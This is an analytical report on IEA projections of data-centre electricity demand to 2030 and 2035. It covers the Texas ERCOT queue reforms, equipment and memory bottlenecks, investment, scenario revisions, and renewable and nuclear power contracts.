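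ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company used to be able to join the queue just by filling out an information form. A speculator could therefore claim a place without a customer, finance or a design, in the hope of selling the project to someone who had them.

Duplicate requests also inflate the total. A developer that needs 500 MW and doesn't know which utility will be quickest has good reason to apply in three places and build in whichever is ready first. The queue then contains 1,500 MW of requests for one 500 MW data centre. Long waits encourage developers to file these extra applications, which lengthen the waits further.

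However, Billo told ERCOT's board that some requests lacked a study because they were stuck in the utilities' backlogs, not because they were speculative. Nobody knows what share of the requests is real. If grid planners plan for every request, customers may pay for lines that nobody uses, but if they dismiss too many, real projects will have to wait.

The queue also can't be used to forecast electricity use. The IEA's model avoids duplicates because it counts servers, which a developer buys only once, wherever the data centre ends up. This helps explain why the Base Case hardly changed while the Texas queue more than tripled.

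### Queue reforms

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. With hundreds of projects competing for the same lines, this was slow and left developers unsure where they stood. *Large Load Development*, by Texas RE, the body that monitors the Texas grid's reliability, calls the old process inadequate for both planners and developers.

The replacement is a batch study, in which ERCOT takes a group of projects of at least 75 MW each, works out how much load each part of the grid can reliably support, and identifies the upgrades that would serve them together. State regulators approved the rules on 18 June 2026, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The first group is called Batch Zero.

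Projects have to meet stricter conditions to enter. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* lists three:

- control of the site, for example through a lease or purchase agreement
- purchase orders or delivery schedules for specialised equipment
- a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt.

The payment should discourage people who file requests at no cost, but it is small for a serious developer. The developer of a 1 GW site would have to commit $50 million. Building the site would cost $40 billion to $50 billion at the $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt that Spencer and Singh give for advanced AI data centres, so the commitment is about 0.1% of the total. A well-financed company could afford to reserve more capacity than it needs. The requirement to prove site control and equipment orders is probably harder to meet.

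The reform has already reduced the total. The law firm Bracewell (2026) put the projects submitted for Batch Zero at about 205 GW, less than half the queue. Utility Dive reports that about 44 GW of projects qualified in the territory of Oncor, a large Texas utility. Another utility, AEP Texas, had contracts for 41 GW of new load by 2030, mostly data centres. Together, these two utilities account for 85 GW, as much as the state's record peak demand. A contract doesn't guarantee that a project will open on time, and AEP says the dates depend on what power is available.

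The projects closest to opening are much smaller in total. In August 2026, 17 large loads had passed every stage except final approval to switch on. They would take about five years to reach a combined peak of about 6.6 GW.

ERCOT plans to hold regular batches after Batch Zero, starting around June 2027. It expects to finish the transmission plan for Batch Zero in autumn 2027, so developers will not know for some time whether the new process is faster.

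Other places are changing their rules too. Spencer and Singh describe "first ready, first connected" systems, which let prepared projects overtake others, and non-firm connections, under which a customer agrees to use less power when the grid is short of supply. Maryland gives priority to large customers that commit to reducing demand when asked and to paying for new power resources. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*, Amazon urged Virginia's regulator in June 2026 to offer a fast track to companies that fund or build grid infrastructure.

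These priorities reward customers that help the grid, but they favour large companies that can afford the upgrades. They also do little for a site that needs a new transmission line, because moving up the queue doesn't speed up the line's construction.

### Clusters and local grids

Growth is much harder to absorb in areas where data centres already account for as much as 20% to 30% of electricity demand. If data centres use 25% of a region's electricity and their use rises by 17% in a year, they add more than 4% to the region's total demand. Worldwide, where data centres use 1.7% of electricity, the same rise adds only 0.3%.

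Developers choose the same places because established hubs have fast fibre-optic links, reliable power, skilled workers and customers nearby, and many offer tax breaks. New data centres there can also use the same communications networks as existing ones.

Spencer and Singh define a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 MW of designed capacity within a radius of 100 km. About 60% of the world's capacity is in clusters. That share will pass 65% when sites now under construction open, and 70% if developers also build everything they have announced. Around 65% of the data centres under construction, and nearly 55% of those announced, are in existing clusters.

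Nearly all the planned growth in Virginia and Ohio is in or next to existing clusters, while most of the growth in Texas would form new ones around Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. Europe's projects are more spread out, though more than half of its capacity will still be in clusters. New clusters relieve the old hubs, but they can create the same problem on another grid, particularly because the newest sites are so large.

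### Transformers

A large data centre needs transformers to reduce the voltage of transmission lines to levels its equipment can use. Grid operators also need them to connect new customers and replace old equipment. In April 2025 the IEA reported that waiting times for transformers and power cables had doubled in three years. A year later, Spencer and Singh put the average wait for transformers at two to three years.

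Manufacturers of electrical equipment are expanding production, but their order backlogs remain large. Siemens Energy has increased its transformer manufacturing capacity by 20%, but reported a backlog of €42 billion for its grid technologies. At GE Vernova, revenue from electrical equipment rose by 25% in a year while the order backlog rose by 30%, so the extra output had not yet shortened the queue. China's large share in some materials for newer power equipment is another supply risk.

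### Gas turbines

Gas turbines can power a data centre directly or supply the grid that serves it. Global orders for them in 2025 were the highest in 25 years and the second highest on record. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year.

American buyers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the world total, which implies total orders of about 130 GW. Manufacturers would need more than two years to fill one year's orders. Prices have risen and waits have reached five years or more, so companies are ordering early to secure a place. As with grid connections, ordering early for fear of a shortage lengthens the queue.

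Spencer and Singh conclude that data centres were not the main cause of the worldwide surge. Their figures allow a rough check:

- Buyers intended about 10% of the American orders, or 5.4 GW, to power data centres directly. That is about 4% of world orders.
- Another 24 GW went to states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing fast.
- Together these orders come to about 29 GW, over half of the American total but less than a quarter of the world's.

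Data centres can't be the only reason for the 24 GW, since those states have other growing industries. Orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres. They grew by a third outside the United States, although data centres had little effect on electricity demand in most of those countries.

The IEA's conclusion is less certain for the increase in turbine orders than for the total. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports a 70% rise in orders for turbines "to power data centres". That is probably the rise in all turbine orders, because the IEA traces so few directly to data centres. If so, world orders grew by about 54 GW, including roughly 35 GW in the United States. Data centres could account for up to half of the global increase, but only if they caused all 24 GW of the indirect orders and had contributed hardly any orders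 in 2024. The IEA's conclusion is still more likely to be right, though American data centres may have contributed more to the increase than their share of total orders suggests.

Manufacturers plan to raise output, mostly within existing factories:

- GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028.
- Siemens Energy planned to go from 17 GW in 2024 to an average of 22 GW in 2025–2027, and to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030.
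- Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned a 30% increase.

These plans would still leave capacity well below the 2025 level of orders. The companies went through a long period of weak demand before this boom and don't want to be left with idle factories. Their caution is reasonable if some of today's orders are precautionary, but it means the wait for turbines will shorten slowly. Developers who turn to on-site gas plants to avoid the grid queue face that wait too, and they usually pay more for their electricity.

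### Memory and chip packaging

A data centre with a grid connection still needs servers. The AI chips in those servers use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor and can supply data much faster than ordinary memory.

Demand for this memory has grown quickly because each new generation of chips needs more of it and companies are buying far more chips. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to Spencer and Singh.

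Manufacturers can make more high-bandwidth memory by switching production from ordinary memory, but this makes ordinary memory scarce too. Both kinds are made on silicon discs called wafers, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity. If a manufacturer of ordinary memory moves 30% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, its output of ordinary memory falls by 30%, and the high-bandwidth memory replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes. Its total output therefore falls by 20%.

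Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Over roughly the first year of that period, stocks fell from almost four months of supply to around three weeks. Manufacturers are building new factories, but each takes about two years to start production, so analysts expected the shortage to last until at least late 2027. The conflict in the Middle East also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories need.

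Analysts estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Spencer and Singh consider this broadly in line with the Base Case, in which the world adds around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. Memory supply therefore allows the growth the IEA expects, but leaves little room for much faster growth before 2028. The limit could tighten if memory per chip rises faster than power per chip, because the same amount of memory would then equip fewer gigawatts of servers.

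If all 427 GW of data centres requested in the Texas queue held AI servers, equipping them would take more than a decade of the world's memory output at this rate, even after subtracting the power needed for cooling.

Chip packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory, was the better-known shortage in 2025. Spencer and Singh don't give a waiting time for it. They say memory became a limit in the second half of 2025, after packaging had already restricted the supply of high-end chips. Adding packaging lines won't help much if memory is still short.

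### Capital

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Leading data-centre operators announced plans to invest 75% more in 2026, about $715 billion, which is more than the entire US energy sector invested in 2024. Most of the money goes to data centres.

The IEA estimates that its Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030. If these companies kept their annual spending near the level planned for 2026, they would spend about $3.6 trillion over those five years. The required investment could therefore be funded without further increases in their spending, as long as other investors covered the rest.

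The largest companies may no longer be able to pay for data centres from their own income. In earlier years they paid mainly with cash from their businesses, but in 2026 their capital spending was set to absorb almost all of that cash. AI companies that normally have plenty of cash issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, and the IEA expects them to become some of the largest corporate borrowers.

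Lenders and shareholders thus have more influence over how much gets built, and shareholders had become more cautious by early 2026. The biggest data-centre operators gained about $2 trillion in market value between March and October 2025, but their value then stagnated. The "neo-clouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing, lost almost all their gains. Chip manufacturers' shares kept rising, largely because memory was scarce.

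Power equipment, grid connections and power plants make up only about 20% of the $3.9 trillion. Most of the rest is for computing equipment, which the companies can order in stages. A fall in confidence could slow server purchases long before it stopped work on power lines. It would also affect the whole world at once, unlike a delay on one grid.

### Local opposition

Some funded projects fail to get permission. Residents object to their effects on the environment and, increasingly, on electricity bills. Spencer and Singh cite a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, of 20 American projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, with $98 billion in planned investment. The count shows how widespread opposition had become, but it doesn't measure lost capacity because it includes projects that were only delayed.

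Opposition can also threaten tax breaks, which at least 37 US states offered to data centres in late 2025. The IEA noted in 2025 that several jurisdictions had imposed moratoriums on new projects while grid operators worked through their backlogs. Singapore stopped new projects in 2019 and has since reopened applications, but for only 200 MW.

Texas had welcomed data centres, but it introduced its own pause in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new connections until ERCOT and state regulators had checked the projects' use of energy, water and public money. The resulting audit covers about 300 data centres in Batch Zero, many smaller ones, and cryptocurrency facilities (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

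The pause delayed the reform that was supposed to speed up connections. ERCOT missed an August deadline for deciding which projects belonged in Batch Zero and said it would not finish the study by April 2027 as planned. The delay would also hold up ERCOT's long-term demand forecast, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). The 17 projects that were almost ready also have to go through the audit. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion. The capacity actually delayed is likely to be much smaller, because few requests become buildings on schedule.

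*Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that Texas environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits by mid-November. Those permits are separate from grid connections, and ERCOT was aiming to file its audit report on 10 December.

Virginia has seen resistance similar to the Texas order described in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In September 2026, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, had voted to pause new data-centre applications. Northern Virginia is the world's most important data-centre cluster, and Spencer and Singh had expected nearly all of the area's planned projects to be in or beside it. A long pause would therefore force some developers to look for sites on other grids.

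## The projection of about 950 TWh in 2030

Despite the boom in investment, the IEA has kept its central projection almost unchanged, mainly because of the limits on construction. In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030, an average increase of 92 TWh a year, compared with an increase of 69 TWh in 2025.

Data centres would account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Their share would be almost half in the United States and more than half in Japan, according to the IEA's web page on AI.

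### How the Base Case reaches 945 TWh

The most important input is the number of accelerators that manufacturers ship. The IEA follows industry projections from Omdia, in which yearly shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. By 2030 the world adds around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, not counting cooling or conventional servers.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres more than triples to around 465 TWh, growing faster than shipments because servers accumulate. Manufacturers shipped far fewer accelerators in the early 2020s than they do now, so for several years data centres will install many more servers than they retire.

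A rough calculation shows how 20 GW a year can lead to 465 TWh if shipments grow steadily, power per accelerator stays the same and servers last five years.

- Shipments in 2025: 20 ÷ 2.2 = about 9 GW
- Shipments from 2026 to 2030: about 75 GW in total
- Average stock in operation during 2030: about 70 GW
- Average draw of AI-focused data centres: 465 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 53 GW, of which 41 to 48 GW reaches the IT equipment at a PUE of 1.29 to 1.10.

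The servers would therefore draw 60% to 70% of their full power on average, slightly below the 70% or so estimated for 2025 from Epoch AI's chip data.

AI-focused sites used an estimated 142 TWh in 2025, so they would contribute about 70% of the growth to 2030. Conventional computing would contribute the rest, about 137 TWh, which is more than China's data centres used in 2025.

More efficient buildings offset a small part of the growth. Electricity use by IT equipment rises from 352 to 732 TWh, and at the 2025 PUE of 1.38 this would bring the total to 1,010 TWh. A fall in PUE to 1.29 saves 65 TWh. Colocation sites contribute most of the saving, as their average PUE falls from 1.49 to 1.33.

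The IEA appears to give little weight to the largest announced projects in its regional projections. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, but in the Base Case the region's installed capacity grows only from 0.4 to 0.7 GW, and its data centres use 3.0 TWh in 2030. A single 1 GW site running at the region's average of 45% of capacity would use 3.9 TWh. The IEA notes that most of these projects are at a very early stage and that cancelling or delaying just one could transform a region's outlook, but a projection of 3 TWh can include hardly any of them. In the European Union, the project pipeline is 2.3 times installed capacity, while Europe's capacity grows by about 60% in the Base Case.

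### The four cases

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* attributes the uncertainty about AI's energy demand to improving efficiency, surging uptake and new model capabilities that can use far more energy. The IEA varies its assumptions about efficiency, uptake and bottlenecks to produce four cases.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 (TWh) | Growth per year, 2025–2030 | 2035 (TWh) | Growth per year, 2030–2035 |
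|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; bottlenecks ease as factories expand and policy improves | 1,008 | 15.8% | 1,637 | 10.2% |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply chains | 945 | 14.3% | 1,193 | 4.8% |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI and digital services as in the Base Case, met more efficiently | 868 | 12.3% | 1,013 | 3.1% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weaker investment, and delays from local constraints and power supply | 833 | 11.4% | 942 | 2.5% |

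Data centres' electricity use grows more slowly in all four cases than it did in 2025. If it kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach about 1,050 TWh in 2030.

In the IEA's tables, the whole saving in the High Efficiency Case comes from enterprise sites, which use 107 TWh in 2030 instead of the Base Case's 213 TWh. Hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more electricity than in the Base Case. Companies appear to move work out of their own server rooms and into more efficient data centres. Only about half of the saving comes from lower use by IT equipment, and the rest from lower overhead. The IEA's description mentions choosing AI models of the right size, making them more efficient and running more AI on users' own devices, but the case depends less on efficient models than this suggests.

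The opposite happens in the Headwinds Case. Hyperscale use is 103 TWh below the Base Case, but enterprise use is 42 TWh above it, and the average PUE is 1.33 instead of 1.29. Slower construction of large, efficient data centres keeps some of the work in less efficient buildings, which offsets part of the electricity saving.

The gap between the highest and lowest cases grows from 175 TWh in 2030 to almost 700 TWh in 2035. The IEA calls the 2035 figures exploratory, and its industry data on shipments extend only about five years ahead.

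Growth in the Base Case drops from 14.3% to 4.8% a year at about the point where those data end. This could happen without a fall in demand for AI. If shipments of accelerated servers stayed at 20 GW a year after 2030, the number in use would stop growing by about 2035, when retirements caught up with new deliveries. But the IEA expects physical constraints to relax after 2030 and acknowledges that electricity use could "surprise on the upside". The projection of 1,193 TWh for 2035 is therefore much less well supported than the 945 TWh for 2030.

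### A narrower range than in 2025

Under the IEA's April 2025 Lift-Off Case, data centres' electricity use would triple by 2030. The IEA has since cut that projection by a fifth but raised those for the two lower cases.

| 2030 (TWh) | April 2025 report | April 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | −20% |
| Base | 946 | 945 | 0% |
| High Efficiency | about 790 | 868 | +10% |
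| Headwinds | about 670 | 833 | +24% |

The gap between the highest and lowest cases shrank from about 590 to 175 TWh. The Headwinds figure rose by 24%, a larger percentage change than the 20% cut to Lift-Off. The tables therefore don't fit well with the description in *The IEA Weighs in* of the Lift-Off cut as the only significant revision, or with the IEA's statement that the Headwinds and High Efficiency Cases are "largely unchanged".

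The IEA explains that the lower cases now diverge from the Base Case somewhat later because investment is strong and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading, but the later divergence can't account for the whole change. According to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, the 2025 report gave a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035. The bottom of the range in the new tables is 942 TWh. The April 2026 report still gives the old range in its chapter on economic growth, apparently by mistake.

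The new range for 2030 runs only from 12% below the Base Case to 7% above it. Some narrowing is reasonable, since 2030 is a year closer and companies have already ordered much of the equipment, but this range is very narrow for a sector where estimates of electricity use in 2025 differ by a factor of almost two.

### Investment and the high case

The IEA attributes the lower Lift-Off figure to physical constraints and local opposition. Rising investment would suggest a higher figure, since the IEA expected large technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026.

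The planned spending would more than cover the Base Case, which requires $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030 for 112 GW of extra capacity. At the same cost per gigawatt, the additional 15 GW in the Lift-Off Case would bring the total to about $4.4 trillion. If leading operators spent $715 billion in 2026 and increased that by 10% each year, they would spend nearly that total over the five years. Not all of their money goes to data centres, but other companies invest in them too.

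Higher spending doesn't necessarily buy proportionally more computing, because part of the extra money covers higher memory prices. Higher spending also can't quickly shorten the wait for a grid connection. These are good reasons to doubt the old Lift-Off figure of 1,264 TWh. To reach it by 2030, data centres would have to add an average of 156 TWh a year from the 2025 level, more than twice the increase in 2025.

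The memory shortage gives the IEA's argument less support. The IEA compares a supply limit of about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027 with Base Case additions of around 20 GW a year, but the second figure is for 2030. If shipments grow steadily, they would be 12 or 13 GW in 2027, about half of what memory production could support. Memory supply would come close to limiting shipments only if they rose early and then levelled off.

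The cut to the high case was therefore justified, but probably too large. A high case should allow for growth at least as fast as the previous year's, particularly when investment is rising by 75%.

### The November 2026 outlook

The IEA's next projection was close to the new Lift-Off figure. *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) is a chapter of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November. In that scenario, data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson also gives this rough figure and describes it as double the current level.

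The Stated Policies Scenario explores where energy use would go under the policies that governments have adopted or announced. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), part of the previous year's Outlook, states that none of the Outlook's scenarios is a forecast. But the IEA builds its data-centre projections into these scenarios, so the 1,000 TWh figure is the natural successor to the Base Case figure.

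An increase from 945 to 1,000 TWh would be about 6%. The actual revision could be smaller, because both news reports give a round number and the IEA's web page on AI still had "around 950" TWh in December. If the figure is close to 1,000 TWh, the central projection has moved almost to the top of the April range in seven months, which would be further evidence that the range was too narrow.

### Why forecasts for 2030 differ

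Forecasters who agree about the growth of AI can still publish very different totals because they disagree about how much electricity data centres already use. The table below multiplies four estimates for 2025 by 1.95, the Base Case's growth factor between 2025 and 2030. The results are illustrations, not the other organisations' forecasts.

| Estimate for 2025 | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 at the IEA's growth rate (TWh) |
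|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 447 | 871 |
| IEA | 485 | 945 |
| Energy Institute | 788 | 1,535 |
| 451 Research | 860 | 1,676 |

The choice of starting point changes the result by about 800 TWh, more than four times the gap between the IEA's highest and lowest cases. When comparing two forecasts, it therefore helps to check first what figures they give for a past year and whether they include cryptocurrency mining.

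Projections also depend on assumptions about how operators run their servers. When Smith and colleagues assumed higher idle power and utilisation, their US projection for 2030 rose by 21%, whereas the IEA's Lift-Off Case is only 7% above its Base Case. The IEA's four cases vary demand, efficiency and delays, but they don't cover possible errors in the model's estimate of how much power today's servers draw.

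Forecasters who start from construction projects or grid requests, rather than shipments, also have to decide how many will go ahead. The IEA estimates that installed capacity would at least double if developers completed every commercial project planned at the beginning of 2026. In the Base Case, hyperscale and colocation capacity also doubles by 2030, from 85 to 171 GW. Developers would have to complete most of the planned projects by then, or replace the ones that fail, so the Base Case is not especially cautious for the world as a whole.

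### AI's other effects on energy demand

AI also affects energy use outside data centres. It could make the economy grow faster, which would raise demand for energy, and it could help factories, buildings and vehicles use less energy. The IEA estimates these effects for 2035 in exajoules (EJ), a unit for all forms of energy. One exajoule is about 278 TWh.

| Effect in 2035 | Size | Included in the World Energy Outlook's scenarios |
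|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 3.4 to 5.9 EJ (942 to 1,637 TWh) | Yes |
| Extra energy demand from economic growth | 6 to 19 EJ | No |
| Possible savings from existing AI applications | About 14 EJ | No |

Even the low estimate for economic growth is larger than the electricity use of data centres in the Lift-Off Case. It comes from a model by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD uses experiments on how AI affects individual tasks to estimate the effect on each sector of the economy, then traces how trade spreads these effects between sectors and countries. It finds that AI could raise world economic output in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8% above its baseline.

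The IEA added this extra output to its models of energy demand in each major economy. Modelled demand rose by 0.9% to 2.6%, or about 0.7% for every 1% of additional output. Demand rises less than output partly because richer economies spend much of their extra income on services, which need relatively little energy. In advanced economies, the high estimate would stop an expected decline in energy demand. In emerging and developing economies, it would raise demand growth through 2035 from 13% to 16%, with most of the additional output in China and India.

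The range of 6 to 19 EJ understates the uncertainty because it is based on one set of economic estimates. The IEA also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. If energy demand responded in the same way, it would rise by more than 30 EJ. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add only 0.9% to 1.6% to output over a decade.

The IEA also reverses the result of a 2025 trial in its list of productivity evidence. It says the trial, by Becker and colleagues of the evaluation group METR, showed that software developers completed tasks 19% faster with AI, but they took 19% longer. The trial tested early-2025 tools, which are now well out of date, and the energy estimate depends on the OECD's model rather than on this list.

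The estimate of about 14 EJ in savings comes from case studies of existing uses of AI, such as adjusting industrial processes, managing heating and cooling in buildings, and planning transport routes. Industry accounts for 8 EJ. In energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium, AI tools can cut energy costs by 3% to 10%. To reach the full savings, companies would have to adopt these tools widely within ten years, despite gaps in regulation, digital equipment, skills and trust. A rebound in energy use could also cancel part of the savings.

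Adding up the three effects would give a range from a fall of about 5 EJ, with full savings and the lowest increases, to a rise of 25 EJ, with no savings and the highest increases. The IEA declines to calculate a net figure because the estimates differ so much in scope and certainty. It has most confidence in the data-centre projections, which are based on equipment shipments and project tracking. Companies may never achieve the potential savings, and the effect of economic growth depends on uncertain estimates of both output and the energy it requires. The IEA's baseline may also already include some growth due to AI, so adding the OECD's figure could count that growth twice.

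Another problem is that the IEA compares the savings with world energy consumption of around 450 EJ, but its percentages for economic growth imply a total of about 700 EJ. The larger total presumably includes energy lost in power plants and refineries before it reaches users. Saving 1 EJ in one measure therefore isn't equivalent to adding 1 EJ in the other.

The three effects are also linked, because widespread adoption of AI would tend to increase data centres' electricity use, economic output and energy savings together. A scenario that combines the highest figure for one with the lowest for another may therefore be unlikely. None of the three estimates fully covers AI that runs in robots, cars and other devices outside data centres. The IEA says these devices could add substantial electricity demand if they are widely used, but it gives no figure.

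## Power contracts, the generation mix and emissions

Most data centres draw their electricity from the grid, whatever contracts their owners have signed. The biggest operators sign contracts for large amounts of wind, solar and nuclear power, partly to fix their costs and partly to meet their own emissions targets. A company can therefore buy as much renewable electricity as it uses while its data centres run largely on gas and coal.

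### How a power purchase agreement works

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator, usually at a fixed price. The buyer knows what the power will cost for years ahead, and the generator gets a steady income that helps it borrow money to build the plant.

The plant doesn't need a direct line to the buyer. In one common form of PPA, the plant sells its output on its local market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. Suppose they agree on $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the market price is $40, the data-centre operator pays the generator $10, and if it is $70, the generator pays the operator $20, so the generator ends up with $50 either way.

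The data centre draws its power from the local grid, where electricity from every plant mixes. Spencer and Singh distinguish this physical mix from the "financial" mix that the company has bought. The two differ because the contracted plant may be far away and may at times produce more or less power than the data centre needs.

### Renewable contracts

In 2025, data-centre operators signed power purchase agreements for more than 40 TWh of renewable electricity, presumably per year. That was about 40% of all the renewable electricity companies contracted worldwide.

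Operators signed about 40% of this volume in the United States and nearly 15 TWh in Europe, up from 1.5 TWh there in 2021. They signed the remaining 10 TWh or so in other regions, where data centres used 189 TWh in 2025, most of it in China. Contracts are therefore scarcest where grids tend to depend most on coal.

Spencer and Singh put the total electricity under contract at almost half of the sector's current consumption. They also put it at 50% of commercial (hyperscale and colocation) demand by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021. The two figures are consistent, because at the Base Case's average growth rate commercial sites would use about 486 TWh in 2027, and half of that, 243 TWh, is also half of what all data centres used in 2025. Some of the plants under contract are probably still to be built.

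Solar power dominates the newer contracts. In the 2025 report, Spencer and Singh found that operators had nearly 20 GW of solar and about 12 GW of onshore wind running under contract in the United States, while almost all the capacity still in development there was solar. Solar farms take one to four years to build and produce electricity at a world average of about $60 per MWh, while new nuclear plants take 5 to 15 years and cost about $90 per MWh. A company that can finish a data centre in two years therefore has good reason to choose solar, although solar output matches a data centre's demand poorly.

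### Annual and hourly matching

Most companies match their purchases to their consumption over a whole year. Hourly matching requires low-emissions plants to cover a data centre's use in each hour.

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner contracts for a solar farm that produces the same amount each day, at a steady 240 MW for ten hours.

| MWh per day | 10 sunny hours | 14 other hours | Total |
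|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's use | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| Solar output | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Solar output that matches use in the same hour | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Surplus for other customers | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Supply from other plants | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The annual match is 100%, but the hourly match is 42% (1,000 ÷ 2,400). This is within the 35% to 45% range that the IEA found for solar alone.

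A battery can store some of the surplus for the night. If it delivered 920 MWh each evening, the hourly match would rise to 80%. On this idealised day, a larger battery could close the remaining gap just as easily. But real weather includes cloudy weeks and short winter days, so the last few per cent require extra panels and batteries that are little used for the rest of the year.

The IEA simulated more than 1,000 cases in over 100 regions of the United States, Europe and China. Each case had constant demand, and the grid supplied whatever the contracted plants did not. For the United States, Spencer and Singh report that contracted plants with enough output to match a full year's use met an average of about 40% of hourly demand with solar alone, almost 65% with onshore wind alone and 70% with a mix of the two.

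Portfolios of wind, solar and batteries that reached 80% hourly matching cost about the same as annual matching. In the United States they cost around $80 per MWh, the same as the average grid price for industry before fixed charges. The owner pays for batteries but buys less electricity from the grid. Nearly 100% matching in the United States cost over 50% more than the grid price. In Europe, going from 80% to nearly 100% raised the average cost from about $100 to just under $150 per MWh. In China, nearly full matching cost only 5% more than grid electricity, because equipment is cheaper.

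The April 2026 report repeats the finding on 80% matching without a new analysis. The result depends partly on the IEA's simplification of pricing all grid electricity at the average industrial rate. Where solar power is plentiful, electricity tends to be cheap at midday and expensive in the evening, so hourly prices would make the annual solar contract look worse and the battery more valuable.

By 2030, Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use with low-emissions supply in every hour. They can't do this with solar alone, which helps explain the industry's interest in nuclear and geothermal plants that run day and night. Google has also agreed special tariffs with two American utilities, NV Energy and Xcel Energy, to bring new low-emissions supply onto their grids.

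### Nuclear and geothermal agreements

Headlines about technology companies "going nuclear" combine two kinds of agreement. The output figures below assume that the reactors run at 90% of capacity.

| | Firm nuclear PPAs | Agreements for small modular reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.1 GW | 45 GW |
| Reactors | Mostly existing | Not yet built |
| Commitment | Most have a final investment decision; terms of up to 25 years | Mostly looser deals without firm financing |
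| Possible output | 56 TWh a year | 355 TWh a year |

The 7.1 GW covers contracts signed from 2024 to the first quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services, for example, agreed to buy up to 1.92 GW from Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. Microsoft agreed to buy about 835 MW from Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, a closed reactor that Constellation was aiming to restart in 2027.

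A small modular reactor (SMR) is a reactor that manufacturers intend to build largely in factories and install in small units. Agreements to supply data centres from SMRs grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. (One chapter of the April 2026 report dates the extra 20 GW to January 2026, but the accompanying chart covers announcements from the whole preceding year.)

The level of commitment varies widely across the 45 GW. Meta has agreements with Oklo, TerraPower and Vistra for more than 6 GW in total, though Vistra's part comes from existing reactors. Other announcements are memorandums of understanding, which rarely oblige anyone to build. One developer, Deep Fission, announced plans to power 12.5 GW of data centres and other large loads. If the IEA counted all of that, its plans account for over 60% of the year's increase.

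Financing is a better measure of progress than announcements. By early 2026, most of the firm contracts had passed a final investment decision, but the 45 GW of SMR agreements had no firm financing. Spencer and Singh warn that a retreat by AI companies would be a serious setback. In June 2026, Kauf still labelled the large block of SMR deals "conditional". The IEA expects the first commercial SMRs around 2030, so cancellations and delays may not affect electricity supply until the next decade. Until then, a total of announced capacity will hide them unless it excludes stalled projects.

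Geothermal agreements are much smaller. Google signed a PPA with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for up to 150 MW of new capacity. Meta has one with Sage Geosystems for up to 150 MW of next-generation geothermal power, which uses oil and gas drilling techniques to reach heat in places without natural hot-water reservoirs. The first commercial next-generation project could start supplying electricity in 2026 or 2027, earlier than any SMR.

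### Where the electricity will come from in 2030

The IEA bases its generation mix on the electricity that data centres physically use, according to *Energy supply for AI*, a web chapter of its 2025 report. It counts on-site plants and the local grid's mix and ignores power contracts.

The 2024 figures in the table below are calculated from the IEA's percentages and its total of 460 TWh. The IEA gives the 2030 total as "more than 1,000 TWh", but the figure of 1,045 TWh is an estimate based on the ratio of generation to consumption in 2024.

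| Source | 2024 (TWh) | Share | 2030 (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 124 | 27% | 360 | 34% |
| Natural gas | 120 | 26% | 340 | 33% |
| Coal | 138 | 30% | about 210 | 20% |
| Nuclear | 69 | 15% | nearly 120 | 11% |
| Other | 9 | 2% | about 15 | 1% |
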